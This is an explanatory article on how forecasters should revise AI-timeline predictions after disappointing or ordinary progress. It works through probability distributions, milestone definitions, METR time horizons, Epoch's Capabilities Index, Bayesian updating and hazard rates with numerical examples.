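# How evidence of slow progress should update forecasts of AI timelines

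## What a timeline forecast is and what counts as slow progress

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, such as being able to do all the programming at an AI company. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to judge how soon they need laws, safety measures or career plans. Because the capability does not exist yet, forecasters rely on indirect evidence, such as scores on standard tests, trials of AI in real jobs, and the rate at which new models improve on old ones. Some of this evidence is disappointing, as when an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) fails at ordinary office work or a much-awaited model only matches the existing trend. The forecaster then has to decide whether to change the predicted date.

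Many forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in the first months of 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls preparing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened. By the time it came out, opinion had reversed. Whether either change made sense depends on what the forecasters were predicting, how they measured progress, and what they counted as slow.

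### Timelines as probability distributions

Careful forecasters treat an AI timeline as a probability distribution, not a single date. The distribution divides 100% of the probability among the possible arrival dates, including "never". Here is an invented example for a forecaster writing at the end of 2026.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
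| 2029 | 13% | 39% |
| 2030 | 10% | 49% |
| 2031 | 8% | 57% |
| 2032 | 6% | 63% |
| 2033–2040 | 17% | 80% |
| 2041–2060 | 12% | 92% |
| After 2060, or never | 8% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the running total reaches 50%, here early in 2031. So this forecaster can truthfully call 2028 the most likely year and also believe, at odds of almost three to one, that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of it. The gap between mode and median comes from the long right tail. Arrival cannot come earlier than now, but it can come very late, and the probability on all those late years drags the median away from the peak. (An average date would be worse than useless here, since no average exists once some of the probability sits on "never".)

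Real forecasts have the same shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AI to advance quickly. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks has its mode in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median, for AI that could take over the world and would double the rate of scientific progress, is 2038, and his middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks "no idea when it will happen" would convey Kokotajlo's view to a policymaker better than "4 years" would. Ord admits that this understates the information in the distribution, but a single number leaves out how widely the probability is spread.

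Confusing the mode with the median can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they haven't, or exaggerate a real change. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a fellow forecaster at the AI Futures Project, helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. When the group released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported a long delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says the press had compared the forecasters' old modal year, 2027, with the new model's output when every parameter is set to its median. That output is neither a mode nor a median forecast, and it can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulations. Kokotajlo's actual median for human-expert-level AI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller delay than a comparison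 with 2027 implies.

### Milestones, and why their dates do not compare

A timeline also needs a milestone: the defined capability whose date is in question. Forecasters use many.

The AI Futures Project builds much of its work on a milestone called the *automated coder*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Full automation of AI research* also includes choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean, a skill that forecasters call research taste. Kokotajlo's distribution above is for a later milestone, *top-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI.

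Even one of these phrases can cover several milestones. Ajeya Cotra had previously counted AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she calls that threshold arbitrary and proposes three milestones instead. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when removing every human would no longer stop output completely. It reaches *parity* when removing the humans would reduce output less than removing the AI would, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise output. Cotra thinks AI research may already be close to adequacy. She expects parity to take perhaps another couple of years after that, and supremacy up to a year more. She points out that changing the definition can double or triple the median for someone whose timelines are only a few years long.

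Surveys show a much larger gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. Their combined median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the automation of all occupations. It is hard to see how machines could do every task but remain unable to do every occupation for another 69 years. Much of the gap probably reflects the wording of the question, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites the same survey for its large framing effects.

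Forecasts can also appear to agree when they predict different events. At the start of 2026, Lifland's median was 2032 for the automated coder and January 2035 for TED-AI. A few weeks later, METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its date matches Lifland's for the automated coder, but it refers to automating nearly all of AI research and development, not just programming. The METR model does not treat coding and research taste as separate skills, so the two forecasts can't be compared exactly.

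Subtracting the median forecast for one milestone from the median for a later one can also give a misleading estimate of the time between them. Suppose the first milestone takes 1 year with probability 60% and 10 years with probability 40%, and the step from there to the second has the same odds, independently. The median wait is 1 year for the first milestone and 11 years for the second, because there is only a 36% chance that both steps take 1 year. The medians are 10 years apart, but the median time between the milestones is 1 year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point about his own forecasts in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). His medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, he expects the wait between them to be around 1.75 years.

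### The time horizon and its doubling time

To say that progress is slow, one needs a measure of progress. The one that timeline forecasters cite most is the *time horizon*, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. One task asks for a script that converts data from one format to another, where the programmer must infer the rules from example files. It takes a person 56 minutes. The researchers then had each AI model attempt the tasks about eight times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

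$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a probability of one half. A model with a 50% horizon of 56 minutes should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks as long as the data conversion.

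The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the model in this example would manage 80% only on tasks of about 9 to 14 minutes. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation, another task in the set, takes a person nine minutes. Because two numbers fix the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. One of that team warned in a note for METR (2026) that a model which gets better at very hard tasks can show a lower 80% horizon because the fitted curve becomes flatter. A forecaster could therefore mistake such a drop for a loss of reliability.

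Time horizons can be misread in other ways. They measure how long tasks take people, and AI models usually finish much faster. The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be very different. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, and people who know the work can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tried real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The figures also apply only to software and similar work. For tasks that require a model to look at a screen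 and operate a computer, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

The *doubling time* is how long the best time horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimate that it was 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold in a year. Shortening the doubling time by about a third, to 135 days, would nearly double annual growth to 6.5-fold.

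To forecast a milestone from time horizons, someone has to judge how long a horizon would be enough, and no measurement settles that. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because a new model had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, his estimate of the current pace, that change alone moves the milestone about six months earlier. Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that even after AI could do month-long test tasks with 80% reliability, he would expect it to take about two more years to fully automate research engineering.

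### Three meanings of "slow"

People call AI progress slow when they mean quite different things, and 2025 is a good year in which to see the difference.

People who say progress is slow may mean that AI has stopped improving. Talk of AI "hitting a wall" suggests this, but it was false for software tasks in 2025. Wiblin observes that GPT-5 was on the existing trend even though the public regarded it as a flop. Even if scores on a test stopped rising, that wouldn't show that AI had stopped improving, because the test may have run out of hard questions. METR now warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a much better model might look no better on them.

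Or they may mean that AI is improving more slowly than it used to. Progress can slow in this sense and still be fast. If the doubling time stretched from 207 days to 300, the horizon would still more than double every year. By this standard, 2025 was not slow. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 so far, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He added that the figures would also fit a one-time jump with OpenAI's o3 model in April and roughly ordinary progress after it, in which case someone measuring only from May might have seen no speedup.

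One new model can't show whether the trend has changed. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom, equivalent to about two years of progress at the long-run rate. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because the same unusually easy or hard tasks affect all of them, and METR is more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one point on it.

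The last meaning of slow progress is that AI has improved less than a particular person expected. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, mainly because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. He had thought it plausible that models would reach a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, about 1.8 doublings short, which is eight months of progress at the 2025 pace. He therefore lengthened his timeline, cutting his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, even though he judged progress on software tasks to be somewhat faster than the historical rate.

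Greenblatt moved his dates later after a year of faster than usual progress because his old timeline had given some probability to a much faster year, which didn't happen. Someone who had expected AI to stall in 2025 should have moved their dates earlier in response to the same figures. Greenblatt also took the year as evidence that progress had not levelled off soon after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and saw a reasonable case that the year made full automation by 2033 *more* likely. But he gave more weight to the fact that progress had not been much faster. Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's distribution has shifted later, while that of Ege Erdil, a well-known forecaster with long timelines, has shifted earlier. This is roughly what one would expect if both were learning from the same middling results, though their reasons may have differed.

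A single forecaster can also judge progress against different baselines. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were running at roughly 65% of the speed in its *AI 2027* scenario. In the same update, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster over the previous few months than he and Lifland had expected in December. Calling a result slow therefore doesn't settle how far it should move a forecast, or in which direction.

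## How probability theory treats a slow year

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. To apply it, a forecaster asks how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis she takes seriously. A disappointing year counts against fast progress only so far as fast progress would have made such a year unlikely. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

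Here *A* and *B* are two hypotheses and *E* is the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the *prior odds*, the forecaster's relative confidence in *A* and *B* before she saw the evidence. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under *A* divided by its probability under *B*. Multiplying them gives the *posterior odds*, her relative confidence afterwards. If the evidence was equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even if the news was disappointing.

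### An ordinary year, worked through

Take an invented forecaster who considers three hypotheses about the underlying pace of AI progress. She gives 25% to fast, 50% to on trend and 25% to slow. The year then looks ordinary, with new models that match the trend and do no better. She judges that such a year had a 10% chance if the true pace is fast, 50% if it is on trend and 30% if it is slow. (These need not add up to 100%, because each is a chance under a different hypothesis.)

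Her prior odds of fast against on trend are 1 to 2. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 1 to 5, so the posterior odds are 1 to 10. For slow against on trend, the prior odds are also 1 to 2 and the likelihood ratio is 3 to 5, so the posterior odds are 3 to 10. Fast, on trend and slow are therefore in the ratio 1:10:3, and dividing each number by their total of 14 gives the posterior probabilities.

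| True pace | Before | Chance of an ordinary year | After | Milestone by 2029 | Milestone by 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 10% | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| On trend | 50% | 50% | 71% | 15% | 55% |
| Slow | 25% | 30% | 21% | 2% | 10% |

Averaged over her prior, an ordinary year had a 35% chance, and every hypothesis under which it was less likely than that loses weight. This includes both extremes. The fast hypothesis loses most of its weight, and the slow hypothesis loses a little.

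The last two columns give the probability she would assign to some milestone arriving by each date if she knew the true pace. When she weights these probabilities by her beliefs about the pace, her forecast for 2029 falls by about a third, from 23% to 15%, while her forecast for 2033 falls only from about 53% to 48%. If her cumulative probability rises at a steady rate around those dates, her median moves later by about seven months.

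The forecast for the near date moves more because it depends mostly on the fast hypothesis. Of the original 23 points for 2029, 15 came from fast progress, and on-trend progress can't make up for losing most of them, since it gives the milestone only a 15% chance by then. On-trend progress gives it a better than even chance by 2033, so although the fast hypothesis contributes 16 points less to the 2033 forecast, the on-trend hypothesis contributes almost 12 more. Greenblatt's revision in August 2025, in a post for Redwood Research, followed much the same pattern. His chance of full automation by 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, so a reader who looked only at the median would miss most of the update.

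A sceptic who accepts all these likelihoods can still update in the opposite direction. Suppose the sceptic starts with 5% on fast progress, 25% on trend and 70% on slow. After the ordinary year, the sceptic's forecast for 2033 rises from 25% to 28%, because the evidence mainly lowers the probability of slow progress.

### When another year passes without the milestone

A year can carry information even if no test results come out in it, because the milestone might have arrived and didn't. Let *F*(*t*) be the running total of a forecaster's distribution at date *t*. If date *s* comes and the milestone hasn't, her new probability of arrival by *t* is

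$$P(\text{by } t \mid \text{not by } s) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}$$

The numerator removes the probability of the dates that have passed, and the denominator rescales what remains so that it adds up to 100%. The earlier forecaster, whose most likely year was 2028, had a running total of 10% at the end of 2027, 26% at the end of 2028 and 49% at the end of 2030. If 2027 ends with no arrival and she has learned nothing else, her chance for the end of 2028 drops from 26% to 16/90, about 18%, while her chance for the end of 2030 again drops less, from 49% to 43%.

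How far the median moves depends on the *hazard rate*, the probability that the milestone arrives in the next period given that it hasn't arrived yet. With a constant hazard of 15% a year, the median wait is always about 4.3 years. A forecaster whose median is spring 2031 at the end of 2026 should therefore move it to spring 2032 a year later if the milestone hasn't arrived, and by another year for each further year without it.

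This drift is familiar on forecasting sites. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) discusses a mid-2022 question about whether the presidents of Russia and Ukraine would hold peace talks before 2023. Forecasters put the probability of no meeting at 80%. Under a constant hazard, that figure should rise to about 89% by October if the presidents haven't met by then, even without other news.

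A receding median therefore isn't a sign of bad faith or bad reasoning, but the repeated forecasts can still be judged together. Someone who has said "five years away" for 20 years, assuming a constant hazard, gave only a 1 in 16 chance that AI wouldn't arrive in that time.

Hazards can also rise over time. The same post considers whether India, with an estimated 160 nuclear warheads, would have 200 by a set date. India must first build the 161st, then the 162nd, and so on, so it is very unlikely to reach 200 early on, and its not doing so in the first few months is weak evidence. AI milestones are similar when they depend on a series of earlier steps. Someone who thought such a milestone almost impossible in 2025 learned almost nothing when it didn't arrive that year. She could learn instead from how many of the steps AI companies had completed.

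A widely shared reason to expect the hazard to fall instead is that the inputs to AI progress may soon grow more slowly. The computing power used to train AI models has been growing more than fourfold a year, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. That growth needs exponentially rising investment, and the research workforce has been growing quickly too. 80,000 Hours expects both to run into bottlenecks around 2030. It concludes, while noting that this simplifies a bit, that either AI will reach human-level generality by about then or progress will slow significantly. In 2025, Greenblatt also expected growth in computing power to start slowing in about four years.

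To see what this does to a forecast, suppose the hazard is 15% a year through 2030 and 5% a year after that.

| Date, with no arrival so far | Median if the hazard stays at 15% | Median if it drops to 5% after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Spring 2031 | Late 2031 |
| End of 2027 | Spring 2032 | End of 2034 |
| End of 2028 | Spring 2033 | Early 2038 |
| End of 2029 | Spring 2034 | Spring 2041 |

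In the right-hand column, each uneventful year through 2030 moves the median more than three years later, because a year with a 15% chance of arrival has passed and it takes about three years at 5% to make up that chance. After 2030, the median again moves one year later with each uneventful year.

The size of that drop is invented, and it may not happen at all. 80,000 Hours notes that new sources of progress have appeared every couple of years, and that AI that speeds up AI research could keep progress going when growth in money and staff can't. The table also leaves out anything the forecaster learns as the years pass. If models come visibly closer to the milestone in 2027 and 2028, she should raise her hazard for 2029, and that could outweigh the lost time.

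A forecaster's estimate of the hazard can fall even when nothing in the world changes, because she isn't sure what the true hazard is. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 30% or 3% a year. She then gives the milestone a 16.5% chance of arriving in the first year. If five years pass without it, the 3% figure becomes much more credible, since at 30% a year the milestone would probably have arrived by then, and her estimate for the next year falls to about 7%.

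For most milestones, non-arrival over a single year is much weaker evidence than the year's results. Suppose the milestone had a 10% chance of arriving during the ordinary year if progress was fast and a 1% chance if progress was on trend. If it doesn't arrive, the likelihood ratio for fast versus on-trend progress is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, compared with 0.2 for the year's ordinary results.

### Updates one can see coming

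If a good result would shorten a forecast, then its absence must lengthen it. This follows from the law of total expectation, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, popularised in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007):

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. So if seeing *E* would raise the probability, not seeing *E* must lower it.

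A slow year can lower a forecast very slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 23% chance by 2029, and a particular breakthrough would raise this to 60%. If she thought the breakthrough had a 5% chance of happening this year, its absence should lower her forecast only to 21%. If she had given it a 30% chance, its absence should lower her forecast to 7%. The size of the drop depends on how confidently she expected the breakthrough, so it helps to write that expectation down in advance.

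Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described how witch trials treated both fear and calm as proof of a woman's guilt. AI forecasters can make the same mistake. Some shorten their timelines after every strong model and dismiss every weak one as noise. Others take each failure as a sign of a lasting obstacle and each success as a trick that won't generalise. Either interpretation may be right about a particular result, but applying it to every result is inconsistent.

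A rational forecaster can sometimes predict which way her next update will go, though people often wrongly conclude that she never can. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example also considers years that look fast or slow. She gives a fast-looking year chances of 80%, 25% and 5% under the fast, on-trend and slow hypotheses, and a slow-looking year chances of 10%, 25% and 65% under the same three hypotheses.

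| How the year looks | Chance beforehand | Forecast for 2029 afterwards | Forecast for 2033 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 34% | 41% | 74% |
| Ordinary | 35% | 15% | 48% |
| Slow | 31% | 12% | 34% |
| Weighted average | | 23% | 53% |

Before the year begins, the forecaster expects her forecast for 2029 to fall, at odds of about two to one. She still shouldn't lower it now, because in the remaining third of cases it would rise to 41%, and the probability-weighted average is exactly the 23% she started with.

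Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, uses this kind of lopsidedness to defend forecasters who repeatedly revise their forecasts in the same direction. He disputes Yudkowsky's remark that a sane person's beliefs would wander at random while other people's moved predictably. In Lewis's example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. She should expect the next piece of news to favour him, since she thinks he will probably win. Good news might raise her forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely, her expected forecast stays at 60%, and a series of small rises would be normal. Distinguishing this pattern from updating too slowly requires a track record over many questions, as does judging whether someone's beliefs have moved too much.

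A forecaster whose median for some milestone keeps getting later may be in Lewis's situation. The law applies to probabilities and averages, but not necessarily to medians. In a distribution with a long right tail, frequent small moves in one direction can balance rare large ones in the other.

Forecasters can expect their probabilities to move only so much, a limit that Joe Carlsmith (2023) applies to beliefs about AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who gives a milestone a 15% chance of arriving by 2029 should therefore think it at most 50% likely that their estimate will ever reach 30%.

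Carlsmith, a philosopher writing about the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, worried that people would break these limits when a new model made an abstract prospect feel real. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be 42%. But the danger doesn't feel real from a distance, so they might say 10% or 18%, then jump to 50% when they meet a model they had expected. Carlsmith suspects that he did something like this himself. In 2021 he put the risk by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards more than doubled it.

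Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with timelines. A forecaster who expected coding agents to improve about as fast as they have has little reason to move her dates earlier the first time one impresses her. She also shouldn't move them later because the public found a new model dull, if it performed as she expected. She may still update slightly on an expected result, because she wasn't certain of it.

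A forecaster can even reasonably expect her probabilities to move away from the outcome she thinks most likely. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign only if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, though the passengers should expect to survive both before and after. Similarly, a forecaster might expect AI to master month-long programming tasks soon but expect the remaining steps to full automation to be slow. When AI does master those tasks, she should raise her probability for the near dates, as she knew she probably would. If the remaining steps then prove slow, she should lower it again, and neither change would be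 a mistake.

### How slow news can widen a forecast

More evidence usually narrows a forecast, but evidence of slow progress can widen it. A reader asked the forecasters at the AI Futures Project whether a year of data from 2026 would reduce their uncertainty about when the automated coder would arrive. They replied that on average it should, or else they were "messing something up". They would probably be slightly more confident if timelines came out shorter or about the same, but they might be less confident if timelines came out longer, because the probability would spread over more years of the right tail. They attributed this to the shape of the distribution and to the slower growth of computing and human labour further into the future.

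If growth in computing power is expected to slow, bad news can widen a forecaster's range of dates as well as push it back. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks the milestone needs between 16 and 256 times today's computing power, and that computing power will grow fourfold a year through 2030 and 50% a year after that. Her range of dates runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030. Then disappointing results convince her that the milestone needs 16 times more than she thought, or between 256 and 4,096 times today's level. She is no less certain about the requirement, in that the top of the range is still 16 times the bottom. But her dates now run from the end of 2030 to late 2037, a range of almost seven years instead of two.

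The three-hypothesis example illustrates the other reason. The forecaster puts 71% on a single pace of progress after an ordinary year, but after a slow-looking year she puts 8% on fast, 40% on trend and 52% on slow. Under the slow hypothesis, arrival is probably after 2033, but no particular year is likely. So she can become much less confident of arrival by 2029 and still not be at all confident about when it will come.

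### Where the likelihoods come from

This arithmetic depends on the likelihoods, which are judgements. In the worked example, the forecaster gave an ordinary year only a 10% chance under fast progress, but a sensible person could easily say 30%. If she had, her forecast for 2029 would have fallen from 23% to 21%, and her forecast for 2033 would have *risen* slightly, from 52.5% to 53%.

A reader of Greenblatt's August 2025 post pressed him on this point, asking why it wasn't an overreaction to a single model, GPT-5. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted the smallest model that could match its competitors, so as to serve it cheaply and put pressure on their prices. If so, a modest GPT-5 was fairly likely even in a world of fast progress, and it should have moved Greenblatt less. (His update also drew on the year's time horizon measurements, so the objection covers only part of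 his evidence.)

A forecaster can also go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose a new model disappoints on one benchmark, then on another, and then a well-known programmer calls it useless. If the three reports were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1 to 5 against fast progress, their combined ratio would be 1 to 125, and her prior odds of 1 to 2 would fall to 1 to 250. But all three describe one model. Once she knows the first result, the other two are likely whether progress is fast or slow, so the combined ratio may be barely stronger than 1 to 5. For each new report, she should ask how much more probable it was under one hypothesis than another, *given what she had already heard*.

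Results from different models are more independent, though models from the same company share methods and sometimes much of their training. Greenblatt reasoned this way about faster-than-expected progress in his 2026 post for Redwood Research. When two new models performed well above his expectations, he thought this alone wasn't much of an update, because some models are bound to be large jumps. He gave more weight to the next models, which beat the expectations he held after seeing the first two.

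Bayes' rule also divides probability only among the hypotheses a forecaster has listed. If the list contains only fast, on-trend and slow progress, it leaves out a one-time jump followed by ordinary progress. Wiblin raises that possibility for Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to deliver six months of progress in three on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Over the next two months, progress on the index returned to about its old rate. He thinks this fits a single very large training run better than a permanent speedup, but he warns that two data points two months apart aren't enough to settle it. A forecaster who hadn't considered a one-time jump would have attributed all of the initial surprise to a faster pace.

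The starting probabilities are also unstable. Greenblatt calls his 2026 guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they shift when he thinks about them again. Carlsmith's estimates of AI risk vary from day to day, and he reports Grace's suggestion that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. He advises against defending an old number just because a large revision would look inconsistent, since the old number may have been wrong. If someone's estimate varies by five percentage points from week to week, a calculated change from 23% to 21% is too small to notice.

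## Measured trends: how a change of pace moves the date

Forecasters mostly use two series of measurements to judge whether a year was fast or slow: METR's time horizons and the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A forecaster can extend either series to estimate when AI will reach a given level, and a modest change in the slope can move that date by years.

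### How METR draws its trend

METR sets each task's length as the geometric mean of people's successful times, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. It checks the AI models' runs for cheating before fitting the success curves that give their horizons. It then plots the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. Every doubling is the same vertical distance on this scale, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

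The estimated doubling time for horizons depends heavily on the trend line's start date. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. On the new figures, horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. A later start date makes the trend more informative about current methods but leaves fewer models to estimate it from.

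The horizon estimates have also changed. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes on the old tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By April, Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) listed GPT-5 at 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

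### How Epoch combines benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend over several years, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. Epoch AI gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Its core is a formula for the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

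$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the scores it has collected. If an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, the scores of a third model that shares benchmarks with both link the two.

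The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By November 2026 their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, had taken the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

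The best score rose about 15 points a year between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's progress on an internal version of the index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. These figures suggest steady progress, with at most a slight speedup.

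It is less clear how much ability a point represents. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that the index resembles IQ because modelling assumptions determine the distances between scores. A step from 130 to 140 may not be the same gain in ability as a step from 150 to 160, so an apparent acceleration could come partly from the scale. The index also averages over skills. On software benchmarks alone, Jaeho Lee puts Astra at 164 and Fable 5.1 at 167, so the model with the best overall score is not the best guide to when AI will automate coding.

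Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that among the models METR has tested, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule of thumb, the horizon would double every 130 days at 14 points a year and every 111 days at 16.4 points a year.

### From doubling times to dates

If the doubling time *d* stays constant, the wait until the horizon grows from today's level *h* to some target *H* is

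$$T = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. Greenblatt's August 2025 post for Redwood Research applied this to tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours), at 80% reliability. He estimated four years at 170 days per doubling. This implies that the best 80% horizon at the time was about 25 minutes, since going from 25 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of 400, or 8.6 doublings.

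| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Wait from August 2025 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Greenblatt's long-run figure | 5.0 years | Mid-2030 |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 4.6 years | Spring 2030 |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's expectation for 2025–2027 | 4.0 years | August 2029 |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 3.1 years | Autumn 2028 |
| 96 days | Pace needed to arrive by the start of 2028 | 2.3 years | Late 2027 |
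| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 2.1 years | Autumn 2027 |

METR's three doubling times describe the same chart, but they lead to dates two and a half years apart. The dates are only for a test result, not for the automation of AI research.

An error in the estimate of the current time horizon has a fairly small effect on the date. If the true horizon in August 2025 was 50 minutes instead of 25, one fewer doubling remains, and at Greenblatt's pace the date moves 170 days earlier, whether the target is a month-long task or a ten-year one. Similarly, requiring a horizon twice as long adds one doubling. An error in the doubling time, however, affects every doubling left. If each takes 200 days instead of 170, the date moves more than eight months later over 8.6 doublings.

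METR's critics mostly dispute the length of the time horizons rather than how fast they double. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. If those people were all too slow by the same factor, the horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unaffected. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such problems matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

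The forecast is also sensitive to errors in the slope. A 10% error in the slope moves the 2029 date by almost five months, while the 2.3-fold error in the level moves it by less than seven. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its ablest people, though he could not test this with the available data. This bias would distort long tasks more than short ones and so change the doubling time.

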